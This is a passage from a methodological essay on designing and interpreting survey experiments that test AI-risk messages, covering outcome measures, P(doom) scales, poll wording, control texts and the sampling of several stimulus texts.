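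Psychologists had a similar problem predicting behaviour from attitudes. A 1969 review by Allan Wicker found that correlations between the two were rarely above 0.30 and often close to zero, and some researchers were ready to give up on attitudes. Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued that earlier studies had compared general attitudes with single acts. Their principle of compatibility requires the attitude questions and the behaviour measure to involve the same action, target, context and time. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) cites a meta-analysis of eight studies that varied only the degree of compatibility. Attitudes towards the specific behaviour correlated with it at 0.54, and general attitudes at 0.13. In a 1979 example shown in a Macmillan textbook figure, *Predicting Behavior*, women's use of the Pill was unrelated to their general attitudes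 towards birth control but correlated with their attitudes towards taking the Pill.

Suppose the campaign group wants people to sign its online petition for a ban on superintelligence this month. The question "Would signing an online petition this month to ban superintelligence be a good or a bad thing for you to do?" matches that behaviour in action, target, context and time. "Are you worried about AI?" matches only the target, and only loosely.

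The principle is about attitudes and behaviour, but extending it to arguments and survey answers is reasonable. In both cases, a general answer depends on many considerations besides the one the researcher cares about.

A narrow measure can also be wrong for a broad claim. Ajzen and Fishbein compared people's attitudes towards religion with 100 religious behaviours. The attitudes typically predicted any single behaviour poorly, but correlated at 0.61 to 0.71 with the total. One believer may give money to the church while another gives time. A campaign group that wants to say its article makes people more active on AI risk should therefore count several kinds of action, since a reader who ignores a petition may still write to a politician.

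### Questions too close to the text

Education researchers have studied the opposite mistake for years, because people who design a new course often also write its test. Slavin and Madden (2009), in *Measures Inherent to Treatments in Program Effectiveness Reviews*, imagine a trial in which some pupils study Latin and others do not. The Latin pupils will do far better on a Latin test, but that is no reason to teach Latin. A test of English vocabulary would be fair to both groups and could show whether studying Latin has a wider benefit.

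Slavin and Madden then compared the two kinds of test in real studies accepted by the What Works Clearinghouse, a US federal programme that reviews education research. In mathematics, the average effect was 0.45 standard deviations on tests of material that only the treatment group had studied, and −0.03 on tests that were fair to both groups. In reading, the figures were 0.51 and 0.06. They selected 17 studies that used the unfair kind of test, so these gaps may be larger than usual.

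Broader comparisons sort tests by who wrote them, which is easier to establish. Cheung and Slavin's review of 645 studies of reading, mathematics and science programmes found effects roughly twice as large on tests written by the experimenters as on independent ones, according to Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021). In HuffPost, Slavin gave averages of 0.52 and 0.19 for the two kinds of test, respectively, from an analysis by Marta Pellegrini. The newest estimate of the gap, from Gilbert and Soland's *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* (2026), is lower, at 0.14 standard deviations across 54 effects from 32 randomised trials. Allowing for uneven effects across the items of a test reduced the gap only to 0.12, so most of it remains unexplained. These figures show that the choice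 of test can matter as much as the treatment, but researchers can't use them to correct the results of an AI-risk study, because a test written by the experimenters can be fair and an independent one can miss what a course taught.

One of Slavin and Madden's examples shows how such a test misleads. Researchers evaluated a computer program that teaches young children to hear the separate sounds in words. On a test of exactly that skill, children who used the program scored 0.85 standard deviations higher than children who had not been taught it. On the same test, they scored 0.46 standard deviations lower than children whose teacher had covered the same material without a computer. The large positive effect showed that teaching the skill works, which nobody doubted, but gave no reason to prefer the software.

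Most people who test AI-risk messages also write their own questions, often while looking at the message. One of Hou and colleagues' items, discussed earlier, closely resembled a sentence in two of their packets. The What Works Clearinghouse calls a measure overaligned if it gives one group an unfair advantage, for example by using vocabulary from reading materials that only that group saw. A useful check for AI-risk studies is to imagine someone who has read a *different* argument for the same conclusion and found it convincing. If she would score badly on the item, it probably measures memory of the text.

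These questions about the lighthouse group's article run from close to distant:

| Question | What a higher score would suggest |
|---|---|
| According to the article, why might companies lose control of AI? | Readers remember the text |
| How likely are companies to lose control of AI systems much smarter than people? | Readers are more inclined to accept its conclusion |
| How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction by 2100? | Readers have drawn a further conclusion of their own |
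| Should governments ban the development of superintelligent AI? | Readers favour a particular remedy |
| Is AI good or bad for society overall? | Readers' general view of AI has changed |

Memory questions are still useful for checking that people read the article. They can also be the right outcome if the claim is only about what people know. The What Works Clearinghouse does not object to testing children on the alphabet after teaching it to them, because reciting the alphabet is the point of the lesson. Similarly, a group that claims only to have told people about scientists' warnings can ask whether they know about the warnings, but it cannot use the answers to claim that people now believe the warnings.

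### When the outcome decides which message wins

Johanna Roniger, a master's student at Oxford, ran an early experiment in which different articles ranked first on different questions. She gave no pretest and randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles she had written. All three explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if someone misused them or they got out of control. The fear version covered only the dangers, the hope version highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

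| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived extinction risk from AI, from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high) | Fear raised it most, then mixed, then hope |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | All three articles raised it, and hope had the highest average |
| Support for a six-month pause on some AI development | Fear raised it most |
| Intention to read or talk about AI risk in the next six months | Fear and hope both raised it slightly |

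The fear article increased the share of people who chose 7 for extinction risk from 2% to 9% and cut the share who chose 1 to a third of its level in the control group. If the four groups were about equal in size, the seven-point increase has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 11 points.

These results support using the fear article to alarm people and, much more weakly, the hope article to build support for regulation. The three articles did not differ significantly in their effect on support for regulation, and if all three worked equally well, the hope article would still have come first by chance one time in three. The experiment does show that the fear article clearly led on perceived risk but not on support for regulation.

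The match between articles and questions may explain part of the pattern. The article that focused on danger did best on the question about danger, and the one that described ways to reduce it had the highest average on the question about one such way. Roniger's own explanation is that people supported regulation more when they thought it would work and when they found the article credible. People who reported more fear also tended to be more supportive of regulation and a pause. But she randomly assigned only the articles, so these links don't establish that fear caused the support. People who were already worried about AI may have reported more fear and wanted more regulation whatever they read.

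A member of the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out that, with only one article per tone, something other than tone could have produced the differences. Roniger agreed that the articles differed in other ways. The policy questions also differed, since the one on regulation compared the proposed agency to the regulator of drugs and medical devices, while the one on a pause first summarised opinions on the proposal. This difference in wording may partly explain any finding that a hopeful tone increases support for regulation and a fearful tone increases support for a pause.

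### What a change in P(doom) means

P(doom) combines several beliefs, and a persuasive article can change them in opposite directions. This is a drawback of using it to measure the effect of an argument about extinction, though it seems a natural choice and has the advantage of being a number.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will build superintelligence this century, and a 20% chance that it would cause extinction if they did. Ignoring other kinds of AI, her P(doom) is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. An article convinces her that superintelligence is more dangerous than she thought, so she raises the 20% to 30%. It also describes growing support for a ban, so she lowers the 50% to one in three. Her P(doom) is still 10%, so a question about P(doom) alone would miss both changes. Researchers can avoid this by asking for the two probabilities separately, or by stating a condition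 in the question, as Kestin and Soares did when they told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The result then describes what people expect under that condition, and a headline that drops the condition will exaggerate how likely they think extinction is.

The time horizon strongly affects how much an answer can move. Roniger asked about the next five and ten years, and the Existential Risk Observatory about the next century. If the danger is the same every year, a 10% risk over 75 years is only 0.7% over five. An article that doubles the long-term figure to 20% raises the five-year figure to 1.5%, and many people would round away a change of less than one point. But a short horizon is better for testing an argument that AI will become dangerous *soon*, because a reader persuaded of that might greatly increase her five-year estimate without changing her estimate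 for the century.

Some people write 50% when they mean "I have no idea". If an article leads them to form an actual estimate, their answers can fall even though they have become more worried. Suppose a fifth of the participants start with this kind of 50% and settle on 20% after reading, while the other four-fifths raise their estimates by five points. The average changes by 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 30 = −2 points, so a successful article appears to have reassured people. It helps to offer a "don't know" option and to ask everyone who answers 50% whether they meant it as an estimate. Researchers should still account for the people who chose "don't know". If the article leads many of them to form an opinion, comparing only the numerical answers means comparing different kinds of people in the two groups.

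A few high answers can also dominate an average. Imagine ten people whose pretest answers, in per cent, are:

1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 90

The mean is 12% and the median is 2.5%. If the article persuades only the person at 10%, who moves to 80%, the mean rises by seven points and the median doesn't change. If everyone except the person at 90% doubles their estimate instead, the mean rises by three points and the median doubles to 5%. If a study reports only the mean, an article that moved one person would therefore appear more persuasive than an article that moved nine. Researchers should publish both figures and, better still, the whole distribution.

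Finally, a percentage point means different things at different places on the scale. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen:

odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

A one-point increase from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, from 1/99 to 2/98, while a one-point increase from 50% to 51% raises them by about 4%, from 1 to 51/49.

Odds are the natural unit for the strength of an argument because of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

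odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. An argument that works like evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 would move people as follows:

| P(doom) before | P(doom) after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |

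An argument that everyone found equally strong would look almost useless among sceptics and very powerful among undecided people if its effect were measured in percentage points. P(doom) rose by almost the same number of points in the Existential Risk Observatory's first study (from 13.5% to 20.3%) as at the Harvard talk (from 50.5% to 56.9%), but the odds rose by a factor of 1.6 in the Observatory's study and 1.3 at Harvard. These ratios come from group averages, so they only roughly describe how individuals' estimates changed.

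Researchers often analyse the logarithm of the odds, so that multiplying the odds by a given factor always counts as the same size of change. But an answer of 0% has no log odds. If researchers replace 0% with 0.5%, a person who moves from 0% to 1% has about doubled her odds, and if they replace it with 0.1%, she has multiplied them by about ten. With many zeros in the data, that arbitrary choice could determine the result. Percentage points are also the better unit for some claims. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster should value each percentage point of risk removed about equally, whatever the starting probability.

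### How wording moves answers about policy

Policy questions avoid most of these problems and have one of their own, which is that support depends heavily on what else is on offer. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and publicises its results under headlines such as *New Polling: Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*. It has also published the full wording of every question, so readers can see how it got its figures. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions:

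| Question | For oversight | Against, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation? | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety tests before release? | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review, or on AI's opportunities? | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, or light-touch oversight? | 68% | 20% |
| Required review, or voluntary? | 65% | 22% |
| A formal review process before release? | 65% | 19% |
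| Standards led by government, or by companies? | 62% | 24% |
| Government testing for national-security risks? | 59% | 23% |

The institute describes these as eight framings of one issue, but they also cover different policies. A voter can consistently want safety tests and trust companies to write the standards. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) shows that six of the questions were each answered by all respondents or all but one, so the poll did not randomly assign people to different wordings among those six. The 19-point range therefore combines the effects of wording, real differences between the proposals, and perhaps question order.

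Two questions about a ban in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) give much cleaner evidence. Both described, in almost the same words, a ban on building systems more powerful than today's until research had shown them to be safe. The ban was chosen by 63% of respondents when the alternative was no regulation, but by only 21% when the alternative was mandatory safety measures. Support for banning new data centres in the respondent's community also fell, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative changed from data centres without AI rules to data centres with them.

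Support was higher still when people had no alternative to consider. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. That proposal is close to the ban that 21% preferred to safety measures. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89% of American adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. Support was 65% when the AI Policy Institute asked about formal review and set out arguments for and against. The populations and proposals differed somewhat, but a campaigner and an opponent could each quote an accurate figure.

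Support for a ban depends on the alternative offered in the question. In a randomised experiment, these differences in level cancel out, but the alternative still changes what the effect means. Suppose an article convinces people that safety measures would fail. Support for a ban over safety measures should rise, but support for a ban over no regulation may not change, because many people who prefer safety measures already choose a ban over no regulation. A group that campaigns for a ban in a country where politicians are debating safety measures should use those measures as the alternative in its question.

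Questions about very popular proposals are also prone to a ceiling effect. In the institute's poll, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, so even a perfectly persuasive article could raise agreement by only 14 points.

### Several items and one main outcome

A single item is often enough for a narrow claim, such as one about support for a particular law. For a broader opinion, such as worry about losing control of AI, several items are better because no single statement covers all of it and because the noise in individual answers partly cancels. If each of *k* items has standard deviation *s* and any two of them have correlation *ρ*, their average has standard deviation:

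*s* × √((1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) / *k*)

With four items and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the standard deviation of their average is 0.79*s*, where *s* is the standard deviation of a single item. If the article moves all four equally, using the average is as good as recruiting 1.6 times as many participants, and it adds less than a minute for each of them. At a correlation of 0.8 the gain falls to about 1.2 times, because the extra questions add little new information.

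Items combined into one score must measure the same thing. The What Works Clearinghouse requires a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.60. Alpha measures internal consistency and rises with the number of items and the correlation between them, so four items with a correlation of 0.5 have an alpha of 0.80. Even when alpha is high, a text can affect some items more than others, so researchers should also report the effect on each one. Gilbert and Soland cite a trial in which leaving out a single item reduced the effect by 40%. Researchers also shouldn't average beliefs and policy preferences into one score for "concern about AI". In Roniger's experiment, that would have hidden the difference between alarming people and winning their support for regulation.

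Testing several outcomes separately raises the chance of a false positive. If an article has no effect on any of ten unrelated outcomes, and researchers test each at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The chance is lower if the outcomes are related, but a campaign group that picks its best result afterwards will still often report an effect that doesn't exist.

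The usual solution is preregistration, which means naming one main outcome in a public, dated plan before collecting any data. The plan should give the exact items, how the researchers will combine them, when people will answer and which comparison will count. Researchers can choose the main outcome by first writing down the claim they hope to publish. If the claim is "our article makes people more worried about losing control of AI", the main outcome could be the average of four items on that subject. P(doom), support for a ban and petition signatures would then be secondary outcomes. The researchers should report all of these, with a stricter threshold for significance, and treat any surprising result as a hypothesis for a new study.

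Roniger acknowledged that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had struggled to choose among the possible analyses. If she had chosen support for regulation as her main outcome in advance, her main result would have been that all three articles increased it, with none clearly more effective than the others.

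## What should participants read, and what should the control group read?

A persuasion experiment can test an argument only if participants read it, even when the outcome question is well chosen. Suppose the campaign group's article spent nine paragraphs on military drones and one on AI systems that nobody can control. Most readers would finish it with little idea of the argument, and their answers to a question about losing control would hardly change. The group might then drop a good argument that the article had barely explained.

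### A survey of AI experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about one in ten replied. Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Software then randomly assigned each person one of four short readings, and afterwards participants rated the nine statements again. Only 87 people reached this last part.

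| Reading | How Field describes it |
|---|---|
| Stuart Russell, *Myths and Moonshine* | A leading AI researcher's summary of the fear that AI will not do what people want |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | A vivid, emotional scenario set in the near future |
| Bill Joy, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* | An influential warning about technology that "focuses on other technologies" |
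| Will Knight, *A New Trick Could Block the Malicious Use of AI* | The control text, a WIRED news story that avoids existential risk |

After reading, the experts were slightly less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated and slightly more likely to think that AI researchers should be concerned about them, but these changes were not statistically significant. Field concludes in the results only that the data are too weak to show an effect, but in the discussion treats the experts' "resistance to perspective change" as support for the idea that they hold two robust and opposed worldviews.

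This survey does not prove that arguments fail to move experts. By Field's description, only two of the four readings were mainly about the dangers of advanced AI. If those two had each raised concern by 0.3 points and the others had had no effect, the average over all participants would have risen by only 0.15 points.

The groups were also very small. A study with *n* people in each of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about:

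2.8 × *s* × √(2/*n*)

With 87 people and four texts, *n* is about 22, and the formula gives a detectable difference of 0.85 standard deviations. Answers to the statement about overstated risks had a standard deviation of 1.19, so for the survey to detect a difference, one text would have had to move its average reader about a point further than another, for instance from "agree" to "neutral". Adjusting for pretest answers would lower the detectable difference to 0.6 points if they correlated at 0.8 with the later answers. Hou and colleagues' seven or eight pages on catastrophe worsened opinions of AI's impact by about half a point compared with neutral packets. Even with that adjustment, Field's survey would have missed an effect of that size about a third of the time, and its readings were shorter, taking less than five minutes.

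The control text makes the comparison harder to interpret. Field notes that Aschenbrenner's scenario and the WIRED story drew similar responses and takes this as a sign that experts resist changing their views. But readers of a story about blocking malicious uses of AI also learn that malicious uses exist. If both texts had raised concern by the same amount, the two groups would still have given similar responses.

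One expert complained that the reading extrapolated "naively from a graph", and another compared it to forecasts by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Both objected to one kind of evidence, probably Aschenbrenner's, and might accept a different argument. Field cites Vael Gates, who interviewed about 100 AI experts and found that machine-learning researchers prefer technical material by other machine-learning researchers to philosophical material. Russell's excerpt, the only one of the four by a leading AI researcher, was also the one participants found most convincing.

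### The AI Impacts polls

A treatment text can also contain too much. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a 2024 poll by Nathan Young and a colleague at AI Impacts, the research group behind the large survey of AI researchers. They polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, including 500 in the main round. Each person gave a P(doom), read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a P(doom) again. The P(doom) question covered both extinction and humanity becoming "substantially disempowered".

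In the first round, 21 of the 40 participants lowered their estimate of the risk, seven raised it and 12 left it unchanged. If people who changed their answer had been equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would occur only about one time in 80. Many of them also said they found the argument fairly compelling. The pollsters eventually suspected that the counterarguments listed under each argument were lowering the estimates. When they removed these, estimates rose overall. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rise, excluding the control text, was 1.3 points.

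The counterarguments are a plausible explanation, though AI Impacts removed them between rounds instead of randomly assigning some people to see them. The rise in the main round is also less certain than the earlier fall, because with 500 people, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 20% to 15% about 6% of the time.

Either version of the text is a reasonable choice. A group that plans to publish a balanced web page should test the page with its counterarguments, because that is what visitors will read. But the result would apply to the page as a whole, so a fall in P(doom) would not show that the argument itself had backfired. A reader of the post suggested following each counterargument with a reply. Researchers could measure the effect of each addition by randomly assigning people to read the argument alone, the argument with counterarguments, or the argument with counterarguments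 and replies.

The argument that did worst at raising P(doom) cited expert opinion, and mentioned that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. Before reading anything, the median participant had given 11% and the average was 24%. As another reader of the post pointed out, people may have moved towards the experts' number. Someone who starts at 20%, trusts the experts and goes down to 10% has been persuaded, yet their answer counts in the poll as evidence that the argument failed. If a text contains a probability, researchers should look separately at people who started above it and people who started below it.

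The control text claimed that AI might contribute substantially to music production. AI Impacts introduced it, like the other texts, as "an argument that advanced AI technology might threaten humanity". It ranked third from the bottom for raising P(doom) but third from the top for how compelling participants found it. AI Impacts thought this counted against the idea that the public can tell real arguments from noise.

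A more charitable explanation is that people were rating whether AI will change music, which is easy to believe but isn't evidence of a threat to humanity. In any case, the ranking is unreliable. With about 45 readers for each text, eleven equally good arguments would typically show, by chance, a gap of about 19 percentage points between the largest and smallest share of readers who raised their estimate. Ratings could also differ sharply from changes of opinion, as when one participant gave an argument four out of five and cut their P(doom) from 26% to zero.

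The polls also varied the answer format. People who answered with a slider changed their answers more often, in both directions, than people who used buttons or typed a number. It is hard to hit the same point on a slider twice, so many of those changes were probably accidental. People who used buttons started with much lower estimates, perhaps because buttons marked "<1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem normal.

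### Choosing a control text

A control text should match the treatment text in everything except what the researcher wants to test. The two should be the same length, because longer texts tire people and some give up. They should also be equally hard to read. Suppose the AI article is dense and the lighthouse article is easy, so that an extra 5% of the AI group stop paying attention and answer at random on the 0–100% scale. Their answers average 50%, while everyone else's average 15%. This raises the group's average P(doom) by 0.05 × (50 − 15) = 1.75 points, so the article appears more alarming because it is harder to read.

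Whether the control text should also be about AI depends on the claim. Researchers usually choose between no text, an unrelated text and a neutral text about AI. In the lighthouse study, where readers of the AI article ended at 22%, the three might compare like this:

| What the control group reads | Control group's post-test average | Estimated effect of the AI article | What the estimate includes |
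|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% | 6 points | The argument, thinking about AI, and the effort of reading |
| A history of lighthouses | 17% | 5 points | The argument and thinking about AI |
| A neutral explainer on how companies build AI | 19% | 3 points | The argument and how the article presents it |

All three estimates can be right. A campaign group deciding whether to send out its article should give the control group an unrelated text, because people who don't receive the article will mostly be reading about something else. A researcher who wants to know whether the argument itself persuades people should give the control group the neutral explainer, because otherwise a five-point effect could come partly from reminding people about AI.

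Neutral texts about AI can also change readers' opinions, and not always in the direction shown in the table. Readers of Hou and colleagues' neutral packets, for example, became slightly more positive about AI. A neutral text can also contain part of the argument. Their two packets on language models both mentioned that nobody fully understands how such models work.

Even an unrelated text may affect readers' opinions about AI. A history of lighthouses would probably mention shipwrecks and the keepers who lost their jobs when the lamps became automatic. This could leave readers thinking about disasters and automation, which would shrink the estimated effect of the AI article. Porter and Velez (2021), in *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, found that researchers use such placebo texts inconsistently and have little evidence to guide their choice. Their solution is to average over many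 texts, so that the peculiarities of any one hardly matter. They had GPT-2, an early language model, write 5,000 placebo texts, and used them in two experiments with 2,975 people in total. A campaign group could get much of the benefit from ten short articles on unrelated subjects, if a person checks them for content that might bring AI risk to mind, such as disasters or automation.

Sometimes the best control is the treatment text with one detail changed. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told three groups of Americans that AI would threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. People who read that the threat was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that it was decades away. The design is a good test of whether the date matters but a poor test of whether people worry, despite the headline of the university's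 report on the study, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. If all three predictions had frightened people equally, the comparison between dates would have come out the same.

Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decision-making, showed 200 people a one-sentence definition of each of 16 concerns about AI, and showed another 203 people the same definitions with longer descriptions and examples. The comparison is useful to someone choosing between a short leaflet and a long one. But if the two groups differed, nobody could tell whether the examples, the extra information or the length was responsible.

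### A text is a bundle

Russell's excerpt and Aschenbrenner's scenario differ in author, argument, tone, vividness and time frame. With enough participants, Field could have shown that one was more persuasive, but not which of these differences made it so.

Editing a single feature of one text often doesn't solve the problem, because readers may infer other differences from it. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) illustrates this with experiments on war. Researchers describe a country that is developing nuclear weapons, call it "a democracy" in one version and "not a democracy" in the other, and ask whether people would support attacking it. Readers of the first version are more likely to imagine a country in Europe. If they are more reluctant to attack, that may be because of the imagined location.

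Two versions of a text are information equivalent if they leave readers with the same beliefs about everything in the background:

*B*ᵢ(version 1) = *B*ᵢ(version 2) for every reader *i*

Here *B*ᵢ stands for the reader's beliefs about matters other than the feature under test. Random assignment does not guarantee this condition, because readers' beliefs come to differ after assignment, when they draw reasonable conclusions from what they read. Dafoe and colleagues reviewed scenario-based survey experiments and found some awareness of the problem in only 14% of them.

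Suppose researchers want to know whether safety testing makes people less afraid of an AI system, so they describe a system to one group as "tested by a government agency" and to another as "not tested". Readers may assume the tested system comes from a more careful company or a country with stricter laws, and be less afraid for those reasons. The researchers can check for this by asking about things testing could not have changed, such as the company's size or location. Dafoe and colleagues call these placebo tests. If the two groups answer them differently, the descriptions changed beliefs about more than testing.

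They also tried three ways to prevent the problem. Asking people to consider the scenario in the abstract did not work. Stating background details, for instance that both systems come from the same American company, worked for those details and closely related ones, but not for others. Writing a chance event into the story worked more broadly. In the AI example, the agency might have had time to test only half of all new systems and chosen them by lottery. Readers then have no reason to think the tested system came from a better company. But a lottery is an odd detail, and people may react to that too.

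A campaign group that only wants to know whether its article changes opinions can test the article as a whole, because that is what people will read. The group needs information equivalence only if it claims that the article worked *because* it quoted an expert or *because* it was frightening.

### Why one text cannot stand for a kind of argument

Field concludes that "expert-backed perspectives" generally got a better reception than alarmist scenarios or media pieces, but acknowledges that the differences were not statistically significant. Even significant differences would not have shown how expert-backed texts are received in general, because the experts rated only one text of each kind: an excerpt by Stuart Russell, a scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner and a story by Will Knight. Researchers would need to test more than one expert-backed text to learn that.

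*Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (Wells and Windschitl, 1999) argues that an experiment using one man and one woman to find out how people treat men and women has, in effect, a sample size of one, however many people take part. It describes studies in which mock jurors watched either a child or an adult give the same scripted testimony. Most of these studies compared one particular child with one particular adult. Some found children less credible than adults, some found them more credible, and others found no difference. Wells and two colleagues then used 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults as witnesses. Credibility varied far more within each age group than between them, and a randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult.

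Trained researchers easily overlook the problem of using only one example of each category. Wells and Windschitl described a fictional study in which a man and a woman asked strangers for directions, and asked psychologists to list its flaws. When the description mentioned only "the male accomplice" and "the female accomplice", fewer than 15% of academic staff objected that there was just one of each. When it called them Frank Miller and Judy Tendore, 63% did. Naming the specific articles exposes the same problem in AI-risk studies. "Fearful articles beat hopeful ones" sounds like a discovery about emotion, while "Johanna's article about danger beat Johanna's article about solutions" makes it clear that the study compared only two articles.

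Recruiting more people does not help. Let *t* be the standard deviation of the true effects of different texts of the same kind, and let researchers test *k* texts of each of two kinds, with *n* people per kind who each read one text. After covariate adjustment, the variance of the estimated difference between the kinds is:

2*t*²/*k* + 2*s*²(1 − *r*²)/*n*

The second term shrinks as more people take part. The first depends only on the number of texts. Suppose *t* is two percentage points, so that most fearful articles raise P(doom) by within two points of the fearful average, and the same holds for hopeful ones. With *s* at 25 points and *r* at 0.8, the standard errors are:

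| Texts of each kind | 1,000 people | 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 2 | 2.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 5 | 1.6 points | 1.3 points |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 0.7 points |

A study with 1,000 people and five texts of each kind is much more informative than one with 10,000 people and only one of each. Westfall, Judd and Kenny point out in *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* (2015) that with a fixed set of stimuli, the chance of detecting a real effect typically stays below 100% even with unlimited participants. They also describe research on the "risky shift", the supposed tendency of groups to take bigger risks than individuals. Nearly all of it used a single set of dilemmas, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative.

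The usual analysis leaves out the first term, so it understates the uncertainty. With one text per kind and 10,000 people, researchers would report a standard error of 0.3 points when the real uncertainty about the difference between the two kinds is 2.8. They can even get a significant result in the wrong direction, which Wells and Windschitl call a diametrical error. If fearful articles raise P(doom) by an average of one point more than hopeful ones, and *t* is two, a randomly chosen hopeful article will still raise it more than a randomly chosen fearful one 36% of the time.

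Using two texts of each kind instead of one helps, but less than people tend to think. Even if the two kinds are equally persuasive on average, there is a one-in-three chance that both texts of one kind will be more persuasive than both texts of the other. A better model is Hoes and Gilardi's set of experiments on whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from present harms. According to the University of Zurich, the experiments used a variety of headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, so their conclusions don't depend on the wording of one headline.

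### Do stories about individual victims work better?

In one experiment, 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia reported their concern about AI risks before and after reading a short story. The stories covered several risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that gave statistics on the scale of the problem. The researchers used ChatGPT to write first drafts, then edited them to keep features such as length and tone consistent.

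Concern rose after both kinds of story, but there was no control text, so some of that rise may have come from answering the questions twice. The comparison between the two kinds is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to read one or the other. Stories about individuals left people 0.06 points more concerned than statistical ones. The published p-value of 0.016 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.11 points, so stories about individuals probably did raise concern more, though certainly not by much.

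The researchers attribute it to vividness, but their summary is inconsistent about which stories were more vivid. The text describes the individual-victim stories as more vivid, while a chart caption calls them less vivid. We can check which is right using their mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that passes through some intermediate step and the part that does not. The analysis multiplies how much the switch from an individual to statistics changed vividness by how much more concerned people were when they found a story more vivid. The product was −0.04. If vividness goes with more concern, as the researchers believe, the first number must be negative, so the statistical stories were less vivid and the caption is almost certainly wrong.

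The analysis gives weaker support to the claim that vividness explains the whole effect. Like Roniger's experiment, this one randomized only which text people read, so someone who became frightened for another reason may then have remembered the story as vivid. The part of the effect that did not pass through vividness was estimated at −0.02, with a standard error of 0.03. This is compatible with both zero and an effect as large as the total.

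*Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, a paper on why people give more to identified victims, lists other differences between individual and statistical victims. People usually hear about an identified victim after the harm has happened, when there is someone to blame, whereas statistics often describe harm still to come. People also care more when victims make up a larger share of the group at risk, and a single victim is the whole of that group, while a thousand may be a tiny fraction of a country. According to the paper, this last explanation has the most empirical support. Any of these differences could have raised concern about AI even if the story was no more vivid.

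A better test of vividness would vary it separately from the number of victims. For each risk, the researchers could write four versions, describing either one victim or many, either plainly or in vivid detail. If vividness is what matters, a vivid account of a poisoned town should alarm people more than a plain account of one poisoned man.

It would also need more risks. Because each risk appeared in both versions, differences between risks such as chatbots and chemical weapons largely cancel out. But the advantage of describing an individual victim may vary from one risk to another. If it has a standard deviation of 0.1 points across risks, then using four risks adds a standard error of 0.1/√4 = 0.05, twice the uncertainty that comes from the participants. The study would then provide good evidence about its own stories but weak evidence about AI-risk stories in general. The story that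 people found most compelling, about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was also set in the future, while the others came from news reports.

Psychologists disagree about why a study should use more texts. Traditionally, the purpose is to let researchers generalise to texts they did not test. In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn (2025) argues that psychologists have thought about this the wrong way for at least 60 years, and that researchers should choose stimuli to rule out other explanations. Averaging cannot remove a flaw that all the texts share. If every individual-victim story described harm that had already happened and every statistical one described a forecast, fifty pairs of stories would have the same defect as one. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, the paper on which Simonsohn's post is based, proposes choosing texts by a systematic procedure that others can repeat, and plotting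 the result for each text instead of reporting only the average. If the plot showed that the whole effect came from the nerve-agent story, readers would have reason to be suspicious. The two views lead to much the same practice, since researchers need several texts either to generalise or to spot a text with an unusual result.

### Checking that the text could have worked

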